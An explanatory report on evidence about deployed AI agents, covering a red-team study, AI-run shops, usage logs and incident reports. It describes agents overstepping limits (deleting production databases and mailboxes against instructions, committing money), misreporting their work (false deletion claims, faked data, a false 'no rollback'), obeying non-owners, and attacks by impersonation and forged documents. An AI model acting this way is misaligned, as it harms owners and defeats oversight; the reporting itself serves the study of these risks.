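In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) report on six agents that they ran for two weeks. All six used OpenClaw, four with the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two with Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to a Discord server. It could run any command on its machine, including commands that rewrote its own instructions. Each agent had an owner, who was its principal, but twenty AI researchers could also write to the agents, and the team invited them to cause trouble.

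The paper reports eleven cases. The damage was mostly to data and privacy, plus some wasted computing. In one case, two agents conversed for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens because a researcher had told them to answer each other.

Several cases concerned who had the right to give an agent orders. Two of the agents, Doug and Mira, belonged to a researcher named Andy. Another researcher, Natalie, asked them to list files, move them and send her data. She had no authority over either agent and often gave no reason, yet they did most of what she asked. A third researcher obtained more data from an agent named Ash. He accused it of breaching privacy, said that time was short, and then asked for a table of recent emails in an exact format. Ash sent him 124 records with senders and subject lines. Most of the records had nothing to do with him. Ash later sent him the full text of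 nine emails.

The researchers tested how agents protect private details by planting a Social Security number, a bank account number and medical information in the mailbox of a fictional owner. His agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for the Social Security number but sent the whole email unedited when a researcher asked for that instead. It had reacted to the wording of the request without checking whether the person asking had any right to the mailbox. A narrower credential would not have helped, since Jarvis had to read the mail to do its job. A rule about who may receive information from the mailbox, like the ones CaMeL enforces, could have blocked the disclosure.

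Ash also reported work as done when it wasn't. Natalie had emailed it a secret, a fictional password, and asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After more pressure, it offered to reset its whole email setup, asked her to confirm, and went ahead. It reported that the secret was gone, but its owner, Chris, opened the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there. The reset had only destroyed Ash's connection to the mailbox, which Chris had to reinstall. Most safety advice recommends asking for confirmation before a drastic step, and Ash did so, but it asked Natalie, who wanted the deletion, and not Chris. Shapira and colleagues point out that when an agent misreports its actions, people and other software may base later decisions on the false record.

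Many attacks failed. One agent refused to pass on a malicious broadcast whether the researcher hid it in encoded text, put it in a picture or surrounded it with fake administrator tags. Jarvis, which had given away the bank account number, refused to alter that number in the stored emails. Doug warned Mira that Natalie was making the same requests of both of them, and Mira replied that it would stop moving files for her.

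Some of these successes were fragile. Doug and Mira rejected an email from a researcher who claimed to be the real Andy and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts. They checked by messaging Andy's Discord account to ask whether it was genuine, but an impostor who controlled the account would have said yes.

Several researchers also tried to pass as Ash's owner, at first without success. When one of them changed his display name to "Chris", Ash detected that the account's permanent ID number had not changed. The same attack worked in a new private chat, where Ash had no record of the earlier attempts. Ash accepted the name and, on request, deleted its memory files. Testing that ended a day earlier would have missed this weakness.

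The study can't show how often such failures happen, because Shapira and colleagues did not set out to measure this and did not document every unsuccessful attempt. Their attackers were AI researchers, who know better than most people how to make an agent fail. The agents were also less independent than their setup suggests. The timers meant to start them without a message often failed, so people triggered most of their actions.

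In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs with live internet access and safeguards switched off.

### Project Vend's first month

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has put agents in charge of several real shops since 2025. It ran the earliest ones with Anthropic, under the name Project Vend.

| Trial | What the agent could spend | Who could reach it | Length | Financial result |
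|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | A starting balance, with Andon Labs as the only supplier | Anthropic employees | About a month | A loss |
| Project Vend, second phase | Nothing until a person had checked the purchase | Anthropic employees in three cities | Several months of 2025 | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
| *Wall Street Journal* newsroom | $1,000, in purchases of up to $80 | Nearly 70 journalists | Three weeks | More than $1,000 in the red at one point |
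| Andon Market, San Francisco | $100,000, with a debit card | Three employees | Since April 2026 | A loss of nearly $40,000 or of $62,000, depending on the report |
| Andon Café, Stockholm | The café's budget | Staff, and customers by telephone | Since spring 2026 | $29,000 more spent than earned in the first months |

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first shop, a small refrigerator in the company's San Francisco office with some baskets and a tablet for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set the prices, kept notes and dealt with customers on Slack. The customers and their payments were real, but Claudius's email tool could reach only Andon Labs, whose staff posed as the wholesaler without telling the model.

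Claudius gave away much of its profit because people asked. It handed out discount codes, cut prices it had already quoted, and gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. It also offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers, so any item marked up by less than a third would sell at a loss. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius said it would end the discounts, but it brought them back within days. An employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others then asked for them too. The shop's worst financial drop came after Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below cost.

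Claudius also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to a Venmo account it had made up. If a stranger had owned an account by that name, the money could have gone to them.

On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, who did not exist. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security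 staff. Claudius then recorded in its notes a meeting that never took place, in which security supposedly explained that someone had modified it as an April Fool's joke. After telling employees about the meeting, Claudius went back to normal.

Anthropic doesn't know what caused this. The setup had misled the model, for instance by telling it that it was using email when its messages went through Slack. A single episode with a model from early 2025 doesn't show how often agents lose track of what they are. But the invented meeting ended up in the agent's notes, and an agent with a bank account could store an invented payment instruction in the same way.

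### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss had largely disappeared by the end of the second phase. Anthropic had switched Claudius to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, look up prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. It still couldn't pay suppliers itself, so a person looked at every purchase.

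Anthropic also added a supervising agent, Seymour Cash, as the shop's chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. However, Cash refused more than a hundred requests for leniency and approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite Cash's management. Cash and the agent it supervised ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its weaknesses, which is a reason to doubt that one copy of a model can supervise another.

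Nobody can say how much each change helped, because the models, tools and instructions all changed during the same months, and the customers were also getting tired of pressing for bargains.

Claudius remained poor at judging authority. When an employee reported shoplifting, it offered the employee a job as security officer, though it had no power to hire anyone and the $10 hourly wage was below California's minimum. During a vote on what to name the supervising agent, it mistakenly concluded that employees had elected a colleague named Mihir as the actual chief executive. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of 400 pounds of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 U.S. law bans trading in onion futures.

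### Journalists as customers

In November 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claudius in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*. Claudius had $1,000 and could make purchases of up to $80 on its own, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. Joanna Stern, the newspaper's technology columnist, wrote an account of the trial that To Vima republished.

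The older version of Claudius resisted manipulation while only a few colleagues could message it, but gave in once nearly 70 could. One reporter spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. Another accused it of breaking a made-up company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging for goods, so it cut every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. A PlayStation costs far more than $80, so a person probably let that order through. By then the shop was more than $1,000 in the red. The journalists later returned the PlayStation, which may be why Slashdot's headline puts the loss in the hundreds.

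After a week, the newer version took over, with Seymour Cash in charge. It refused price cuts until the reporter who had invented the Soviet story forged a company document and board minutes. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Cash's powers and stopped all sales for profit. The two agents discussed this, accepted it, and made everything free again.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius lost track of its original instructions because its context had filled up with conversation. Anthropic also said that the model had fewer safeguards than the one its customers use. The journalists were unusual customers, because the shop's failure would at worst give them a funny story. Few people would send a vending machine 140 messages to get a free bag of crisps, though they might for a refund of several hundred dollars.

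A later agent from Andon Labs did better against a forged letter. In June 2026, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that about 25 journalists at *Fortune* had tried to mislead the agent, which was buying supplies for a conference. One sent a fake letter on hotel notepaper that named senior staff, and the agent rejected it, though a single case is little evidence that forgery no longer works. The agent also refused to buy firearms and marijuana. But dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it, and it lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before the conference. The goods arrived just in time. Ash had also made false records a few months earlier.

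### What a simulated shop leaves out

Before it opened any real shops, Andon Labs built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a language model runs a vending machine business. A simulation lets testers start many models from the same position and repeat each run. But someone has to program the customers, and probably wouldn't think to include a trade in onions or a coup by forged minutes. Live trials mainly add surprises like these.

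Live trials can also affect the people involved. At Andon Market, a gift and book shop in San Francisco, an AI agent named Luna manages three employees. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, relaying a report by the *New York Times*, says that Luna approved every request for time off, even when this left the shop without staff and forced it to close. Luna also posted one employee's salary in a public channel. When another employee asked for an advance on her pay, Luna offered to send the money by Venmo, though it had no Venmo account.

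In August 2026, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, as Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it wrote and had to be reminded of it before the dismissal. Andon Labs legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so the workers have more protection than they would at an ordinary business managed by an agent. The company has also had to step in several times because Luna overlooked employment law, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026).

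Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, told etailment's sources that more ruthless models had made more profit in tests. That would count as success in a simulation that scores only profit, but in the shop an employee would have to work for a ruthless model.

Reports of Luna's losses conflict. Entrepreneur says the shop had lost $62,000 after four months, while etailment says a little over $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left after five, a loss of just under $40,000. One of them may have confused the money lost with the money remaining. Etailment puts revenue at about $20,000 and the cost of running the AI model at about the same, so the two cancel out. Rent is $7,500 a month, or $37,500 for five months, which would account for almost all of the smaller loss and leave next to nothing for wages and stock. The smaller loss therefore makes sense only if Andon Labs paid some of the costs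 from other funds.

The café in Stockholm has done no better. Its agent, Mona, at first used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and spent about $38,000 against revenue of $9,000, according to the Israeli news site ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*. Among other things, it ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. Andon Labs then switched to GPT-5.5, and Mona cut back its orders. This is weak evidence that the new model was better, because it comes from a single café and any owner might order less after the first few months. By November 2026, the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days the AI model cost at least as much as the café took in, according to Tuutti (2026), *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

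As an AI agent, Mona couldn't get BankID, an app tied to a person's national identity number. Signing a contract or dealing with the authorities in Sweden usually requires it. Swedish newspapers reported that Mona found ways around this requirement.

Petersson is more optimistic about vending machines. He told Lichtenberg that after six months the machine in Anthropic's office was doing so well that it became boring, and that he doubted people could do much better. He is not a neutral judge, because his company builds these agents. He conceded that they do best in simple businesses and that shops and cafés are messier.

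### Project Deal and the part played by luck

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when 69 of the company's employees let agents buy and sell their belongings. Each agent had $100 to spend and took its instructions from an interview of less than ten minutes. The agents posted offers on Slack and haggled with one another. Nobody was trying to trick them, and no employee could approve a deal or step in. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one for a snowboard identical to the one the buyer already owned. The employees then exchanged the goods.

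Unlike the shops, this trial had a comparison group. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, Anthropic randomly assigned each employee's agent either Opus or the smaller Haiku 4.5. Employees made about two more deals when they had Opus. When Opus sold an item in one mixed market and Haiku sold the same item in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average, compared with a median price of only $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

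The employees hardly noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked Opus's results higher and 11 ranked Haiku's higher. If they had chosen at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time. A customer with a weak shopping agent may therefore pay more for years without finding out.

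However, the employees exchanged goods according to only one of the four markets, and every agent in that market used Opus. The comparison therefore relies on deals that were never carried out, although the employees didn't learn which market was real until afterwards. They were also volunteers dealing with colleagues. One asked his agent not to haggle much because he wanted his co-workers to think he was nice, whereas a used-car dealer would give an agent different instructions.

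Luck has more influence on trading contests such as Alpha Arena, in which language models trade with real money, because price movements can easily outweigh differences in skill. Suppose six models have no skill, and each model's return varies around zero with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. On average, the best of the six will still be up by about 38% and will look skilled. If a model had a real advantage of 5 points per contest, measuring it to within 5 points either way would take about 144 independent contests. With $10,000 at stake for each model, each contest would need $60,000, some of which would be lost.

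## Usage data and surveys

Company logs are better evidence than live trials of how much people use agents and for what, because they cover millions of actions that people delegated for their own reasons. A live trial follows only a few agents selected for observation. However, company logs seldom record whether the results were good.

### Anthropic's logs

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy uses two samples, both from late 2025 and early 2026, before Muse existed. The first is 998,481 tool calls picked at random from Anthropic's API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude. Anthropic could examine each call and the text around it but couldn't link the calls into whole tasks. The second sample comes from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow a session from start to finish.

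Claude Code usually worked alone only briefly. A *turn* lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, and the median turn was about 45 seconds. In early January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. About three months earlier, that cutoff was under 25 minutes. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and newcomers gave Claude smaller jobs.

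Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It notes that the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, and that METR put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours. It warns that the two measures aren't directly comparable. A model fails half the time on tasks as long as its horizon, so a programmer who checks on Claude every minute may be right to do so.

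People approved fewer actions individually as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving every step.

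That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some people may have taken a while to change the setting. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who had a bad experience early may have left before reaching 750 sessions. Watching for trouble also suits programming better than the passenger's refund, because an agent can click "accept" on a voucher in a moment.

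Claude often stopped on its own. Anthropic classified 12% of these stops as requests for missing credentials or access, and 11% as requests for approval before acting. A user who wants a half-finished task completed has reason to grant whatever access Claude requests, and may not think to withdraw it later.

On the API, 73% of tool calls appeared to involve a person in some way. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, so people seemed to supervise less where there was more to check. The true figures are probably lower, because Claude classified the calls, and when Anthropic checked a sample by hand, it found that Claude had sometimes identified a person's involvement where there was none. However, a customer's staff may have reviewed some of the work later, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

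Only 0.8% of the tool calls appeared to be irreversible, or about 8,000 in the sample. The share of tasks that include an irreversible action can be very different. If an agent makes 125 tool calls on each errand, nearly all of them to search and read, and the last one sends an email, then 0.8% of its actions are irreversible even though every errand includes one. Long coding jobs with hundreds of file edits also take up more of the sample than short errands do, which probably lowers the percentage further.

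Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls, while finance and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few percent. In one group of calls, agents traded cryptocurrency for profit. On scales from 1 to 10, Claude gave this group an average of 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk, half the risk score for showing someone a patient's medical records. Anthropic treats the scores as rough comparisons, and many of the riskiest calls looked like security tests. The logs therefore don't show how much real money agents were handling, even on Anthropic's own service.

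In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people, Anthropic says that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. People who use an agent that much get plenty of practice supervising it, unlike someone who uses one to book two flights a year.

### Other makers' logs, and what they disclose about safety

Perplexity published a study in December 2025 of how people use the agent in its browser, Comet. According to Anthropic's summary, the main finding is that people use it mostly for productivity and learning tasks. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), an analysis of 177,000 MCP tools, adds that people in knowledge-intensive occupations do most of the delegating. It also reports that people in richer countries use Perplexity, Claude and ChatGPT more, but cautions that nearly all such research covers American platforms. Much less is known about agents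 in China.

OpenAI's study of Codex, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), treats individual customers, organisations and OpenAI's own employees as separate groups. The employees have no usage limits and share tips about what works, so the study presents them as a preview of how others may use agents later. Individual customers vary much more and have often not made Codex part of their routine. The employees' usage is probably a better guide to future use in software companies than in households, because the employees work with people who can fix the agent.

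Developers publish much less about safety than about use. In the first edition of *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found ample information about what agents could do but little about how developers managed the risks. In the new edition a year later, Staufer and colleagues gave Perplexity's Comet the highest autonomy rating. Once a user starts a task, Comet carries on without the approval steps that ChatGPT agent requires for sensitive operations. Staufer and colleagues found no agent-specific safety evaluation of Comet and no outside testing. Perplexity has published research on reducing prompt injection, but no results for Comet.

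The index is evidence only about what companies disclose, since a company may have run tests and kept the results private. Still, customers choosing between browsers can't use unpublished results. The latest edition doesn't cover Muse, the consumer agent with the most publicity, because it came out in February 2026, seven months before Muse did.

### How many people use Muse

Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors on 21 October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. That is under 3% of the two countries' population. A person can set up an account out of curiosity and never connect anything to it, though news reports often call all account holders users.

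| What someone counted | Figure for Muse | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | 10.9 million by late October | Sensor Tower, an app-tracking company, by estimate |
| Accounts | More than 10 million | Meta |
| Daily users | About a quarter of those, or roughly 2.5 million | Meta |
| People who shop with it | Over a quarter of users in one report, unclear in others | Meta |
| People who have connected a card or bank account | No figure in reports of Meta's call | Meta, and partly the payment firms |

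The download figures come from The Daily Upside's *Meta’s Muse Is Everywhere and Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result*, which adds that ChatGPT's app took 123 days to reach 10 million. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) cites an estimate that Muse took up 39% of Meta's advertising budget in the first weeks of October. It also reports that 30% of American users were still using the app after seven days. Marketing Brew's *Meta’s Muse is popular, but personal agents still face barriers to adoption* puts the figure at 23% after 14 days, compared with an average of 16% for rivals such as ChatGPT and Claude.

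Download figures are less precise than they look. Netpeak's *Business Apps in the US*, a marketing company's blog post, estimates that Americans installed Claude about 1.65 million times in October 2026. The tracking company Apptopia estimates about 4 million for the same month, as reported in Head Topics' *Apptopiaデータ分析*. These estimates differ by a factor of 2.4, so Sensor Tower's estimate for Muse could be well off too, although Meta's own count of accounts makes a very large error unlikely.

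No other maker of consumer agents has a good figure to compare with Muse's. OpenAI's Dots was open only to high-paying customers in October, and Anthropic announced its own app, Claude Duet, as a research preview on the day of Meta's call. Codex had two million weekly users in March, but most of them used it for programming.

Apptopia also found that in November, 27% of Claude's American users had used Muse in the previous 30 days, compared with 16% of ChatGPT's. Head Topics' account needs some caution because it wrongly names Anthropic as Muse's maker, but one of its comparisons is a good example of self-selection. Among people who used Claude before Muse came out, 68% of those who tried Muse were still using Claude 45 days later, compared with 54% of those who didn't. Apptopia sees this as the two apps reinforcing each other. A simpler explanation is that keen users of AI try new apps and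 also keep their old ones. Similarly, if Muse's users report few problems, that may be because careful or technically confident people were the first to connect their accounts.

### What people buy through agents

Zuckerberg said that shopping was the most common use of Muse, but news outlets disagree about the figures he gave. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* reports that people spend an average of $200 per purchase. Marketing Brew reports that over 25% of users had shopped with Muse and that the average purchase was above $200. Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* reports that more than a quarter of all users spend over $200 on average. Cadena 3's *Muse de Meta supera los 10 millones de usuarios* reports that more than a quarter of active users shop.

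Estimates of total spending differ by a factor of ten depending on which report of the same sentence from the call is used. In Marketing Brew's version, about 2.5 million people have shopped with Muse. If each bought at least one thing at the average price, they spent at least $500 million in six weeks. Cadena 3's version leaves the number of shoppers unknown. If there were a million, a quarter of them spent over $200 at a time, and the total could be as low as $50 million. None of the four reports gives the number of purchases.

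The average purchase can also be far from the typical one. If ten people use Muse, and nine spend $50 while the tenth buys a $1,600 flight, the average is $205. A mistake would cost nine of them $50 and the tenth $1,600.

Zuckerberg also said that demand was so high that he had to get Stripe to raise credit limits (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). According to Cadena 3, Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts, told Meta that it had never seen similar activity on its connector from any other service. Both remarks suggest that many people have connected their money to Muse. But both are second-hand, neither includes a number, and Meta plans to take a share of the sales, which gave Zuckerberg a strong incentive to make them sound large.

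Nobody can count all agent purchases. Stripe can count the payments that Muse makes through Link, and Plaid can count the bank connections it handles. But when an agent pays with a card that the customer has stored at a shop, the purchase looks like any other order. Shops could try to recognise agents by the traces they leave, as *FP-Agent* (2026) does with seven browsing agents. Amazon has shut Muse out altogether, according to PYMNTS's *Is Muse Really the Answer to Meta’s AI Woes?* (2026), so Muse's figures exclude purchases from one of the largest online shops.

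The number of participating merchants is a poor substitute for the number of purchases. Merchants signed up for OpenAI's Instant Checkout, but OpenAI has since closed it. PYMNTS sees this as a sign that shoppers won't necessarily buy inside an agent just because they can.

Meta's executives have also described individual successes. IBTimes Australia's *Meta Takes Muse AI Agent to 200 Million Small Businesses* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, speaking at the company's September conference, said Muse had tracked down unclaimed refunds and cut somebody's cable bill by $85 a month. The passenger needs this kind of help, but we can't estimate her chances without knowing how many people asked Muse for a refund and didn't get one.

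### Companies

Large companies have moved further than households. In a survey that the consulting firm McKinsey published in August 2026, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents. Only 37% of all respondents reported any effect on earnings. The two percentages describe different groups of firms, so they don't show whether the companies scaling agents are the ones making money from them. "Scaling" is also the respondents' own description, and an executive might use it for anything from a coding agent in one department to software that pays suppliers.

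Some companies, by contrast, have restricted Muse's access because of security concerns, CNA reports. Their employees might otherwise connect a work mailbox to a personal agent, and the company would carry much of the risk.

### What people tell surveys

In a survey by Feedvisor, which sells software to online retailers, more than 15% of consumers said they used ChatGPT to research products and 10% said they had used it to make a purchase. Marketing Brew's article on the survey omits the number of respondents and the wording of the questions. The 10% figure looks too high if it means ChatGPT placed the order, since OpenAI had closed its checkout feature by then. Many of these people probably asked ChatGPT what to buy and then bought it themselves.

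Wording matters even more in surveys about trust. "Would you let an AI assistant shop for you?" could mean anything from comparing prices to spending money. Fewer people would probably say yes to "Would you let it spend up to $120 from your bank account without asking you first?", which is much closer to what a spending mandate permits. Neither question measures what people do when the agent is already installed and they have to approve its permissions to book a cheap flight.

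Low public trust is compatible with Muse's fast growth. If 90% of Americans and Canadians refused to let an agent pay for anything, the rest would still number more than 30 million, about three times as many as had set up Muse by October. But Eric Schmitt, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Marketing Brew that widespread distrust could hold shopping agents back, and that a little buyer's remorse could put people off. The next 10 million accounts may therefore be harder to win than the first, and their owners may be less inclined to grant access.

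In *Meta's AI bot won't revolutionise your finances*, Davies expects caution and inertia to make people slow to use agents even for credit card rewards, where an agent could earn them something for little effort or risk. If he is right, Hedges' forecast of agents moving trillions of dollars between banks is too early, because it assumes that many customers will hand over a much riskier job. Muse's shopping figures don't settle the matter, because buying a $200 item with a one-time card number requires far less trust than letting an agent move one's savings.

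Another problem with online surveys about agents is that an agent may be answering. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested browser agents on a survey in February 2026. Claude and Perplexity each completed nine of ten attempts when the prompts gave them opinions to express. They were more reluctant when the prompts were about evading detection, and Claude completed only three attempts and Perplexity two. Usage limits and subscription costs still make this a poor way to earn money from surveys. But the people most likely to try it already delegate tasks to agents, and a survey on trust in agents would count their answers as the public's.

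## Incident reports

Unlike most company logs, incident reports record how delegated tasks turned out, but they cover only tasks that went badly enough for someone to publish an account. In most of the cases below, the agent's owner had connected it to something valuable and given it an ordinary job, and nobody was trying to mislead it.

### Replit's agent and the deleted database

Replit is an online service where people build software by telling an agent what they want. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was testing it on a project with a live database. Because he built the project on Replit, its agent had access to both the code and the data.

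Fortune (2025) reports that the agent wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It did this during a freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the live system. Lemkin had also told the agent not to change any code without his permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025).

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, and he seems to have believed this at first. But Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, described a rollback feature that returns a project to an earlier checkpoint and reverses any changes to the database. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried it against the agent's advice and got his data back. If he had trusted the agent, he might have spent weeks rebuilding records that Replit still had. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, which summarises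 press reports, adds that the agent had produced fake data and invented test results.

The freeze, whatever its form, did not remove the agent's write access. A credential that let the agent read the live database but change only a copy would have prevented the loss, even if the agent had ignored every instruction.

Most of the coverage is based on Lemkin's own posts, so the articles about the case are mostly not independent accounts. His posts are fairly believable on the main point because he later reported the recovery too, even though it made his story less dramatic.

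### How much email OpenClaw deleted

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026, she connected OpenClaw to her main mailbox after it had handled a small test mailbox well for weeks. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to.

The real mailbox was too large for the model's context. When that happens, OpenClaw replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, which is called *compaction*. In the posts that Willison quotes, Yue says that her instruction disappeared during compaction. The agent then started clearing out the mailbox. One of its commands was to trash everything from before 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep.

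Yue's screenshot shows her asking the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. At 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting OpenClaw and shut down every process on it.

Accounts of how much she lost differ widely:

| Who gave the figure | Emails affected |
|---|---|
| TechBriefly (2026) | More than 200 deleted |
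| The agent, in a message Yue published | "Hundreds" trashed and archived |
| The New York Times, in an article republished as The Star's *AI agents* (2026) | Deleted "by the thousands" |
| Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California, at a conference in March | The entire mailbox |

The best estimate is that the agent deleted a few hundred emails. The agent's message, which appears in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, is closest to the event and fits the lowest figure, but it isn't conclusive because agents sometimes misreport what they have done. Crawford's version, in Ahmed's (2026) *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, is the least likely because the command in the screenshot excluded recent messages and those on the list.

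Some of the messages were only archived, so Yue still had them. The agent was working in Gmail, which normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so she could probably have restored the rest. None of these accounts mentions whether she did.

Read-only access would have prevented the incident, because an agent can suggest deletions without being able to delete anything. Yue called her decision a "rookie mistake". She had relied on an instruction in the conversation, and the software meant to carry the conversation forward dropped that instruction.

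After the deletion, Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her rule. It replied that it did and that it had broken it. Her question had just repeated the rule, so the reply doesn't show that the model still had the rule during the deletion, and it doesn't contradict her explanation. The agent also saved a note to itself to get approval in future. The note may help, but only if the model retrieves and follows it, whereas a read-only token would block deletions even if the model did neither.

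The Daily Star cites a Bloomberg report that OpenClaw sent more than 500 unwanted messages after another user, software engineer Chris Boyd, connected it to his iMessage account. Unlike moving messages to a trash folder, sending them could not be undone.

### A test task that deleted a live database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a task in the company's *staging environment*, a test copy of the system. The agent deleted the live database and the backups stored on the same volume, according to the company's founder (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

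The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page reports that the agent used an access token with a broad scope for Railway, the cloud company that stored PocketOS's data. No one had attacked the agent or asked it to touch the live system, but the token also worked there. The incident disrupted the business of rental companies that depended on PocketOS.

Railway's safeguard against this kind of mistake had worked for years, but it covered only deletions made on the company's website. If someone deleted a volume there, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing the data. If a program sent the same request through the API, Railway erased the volume immediately and permanently, according to a company explanation quoted by Tom's Hardware. Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that most of the places where people click have protections like the delay, but that agents tend to use the API.

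Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. It also recovered PocketOS's data from a snapshot it kept for emergencies. Crane published his account before the recovery, so anyone who read only his account would think the data was permanently lost.

PocketOS was also lucky in how the agent deleted the data. Another Railway customer, a children's science education business, later lost a database through an accidental command inside the database and asked for the same help. A reply in the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* explained that the cases differed because Railway keeps a snapshot in case someone deletes a whole volume, and the second customer's volume was still there, with only its contents missing.

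A token limited to the staging environment would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, but the company may not have been able to get one. After the incident, Railway promised to review how finely customers can limit their tokens, which suggests that the existing options were fairly coarse.

### A 24,000-franc promise from a sleeping user's agent

Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a small startup in San Francisco, wanted to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos. One evening in January 2026, he asked an agent to arrange it and went to bed. The agent, made with a product called Tasklet, could search the web and send text messages for him. It looked for people connected with the event, wrote to them and had a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland.

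By the morning Heyneman had his speaking slot. According to The Star, the agent had also agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, against his original instructions. He couldn't pay that, and the organisers threatened to bar him. In the end he paid nearly €4,000 to attend. His loss may have been smaller, because he did get to go to Davos and might have had to pay something anyway.

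There is no sign that the businessman tricked the agent. He may have just offered a sponsorship to what looked like a willing customer. Andrew Lee, Tasklet's founder, suggested in CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* that such problems can arise when a user's instructions conflict. An agent told both to secure a slot and to avoid spending much may be unable to do both. Lee's explanation is plausible, but it places the fault with the customer rather than with his product.

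A spending limit would not have prevented this, because the agent didn't spend anything. It made a promise, as Air Canada's chatbot had, and needed only the ability to send messages to do so. Heyneman could have let it draft messages without sending them, as Lee recommends, but then it could not have negotiated overnight, as Heyneman had asked. A middle course would be to let it send ordinary questions but hold back any message that mentions a price. This would require software to recognise such messages, and the software would miss some.

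### A gift of 52 million tokens

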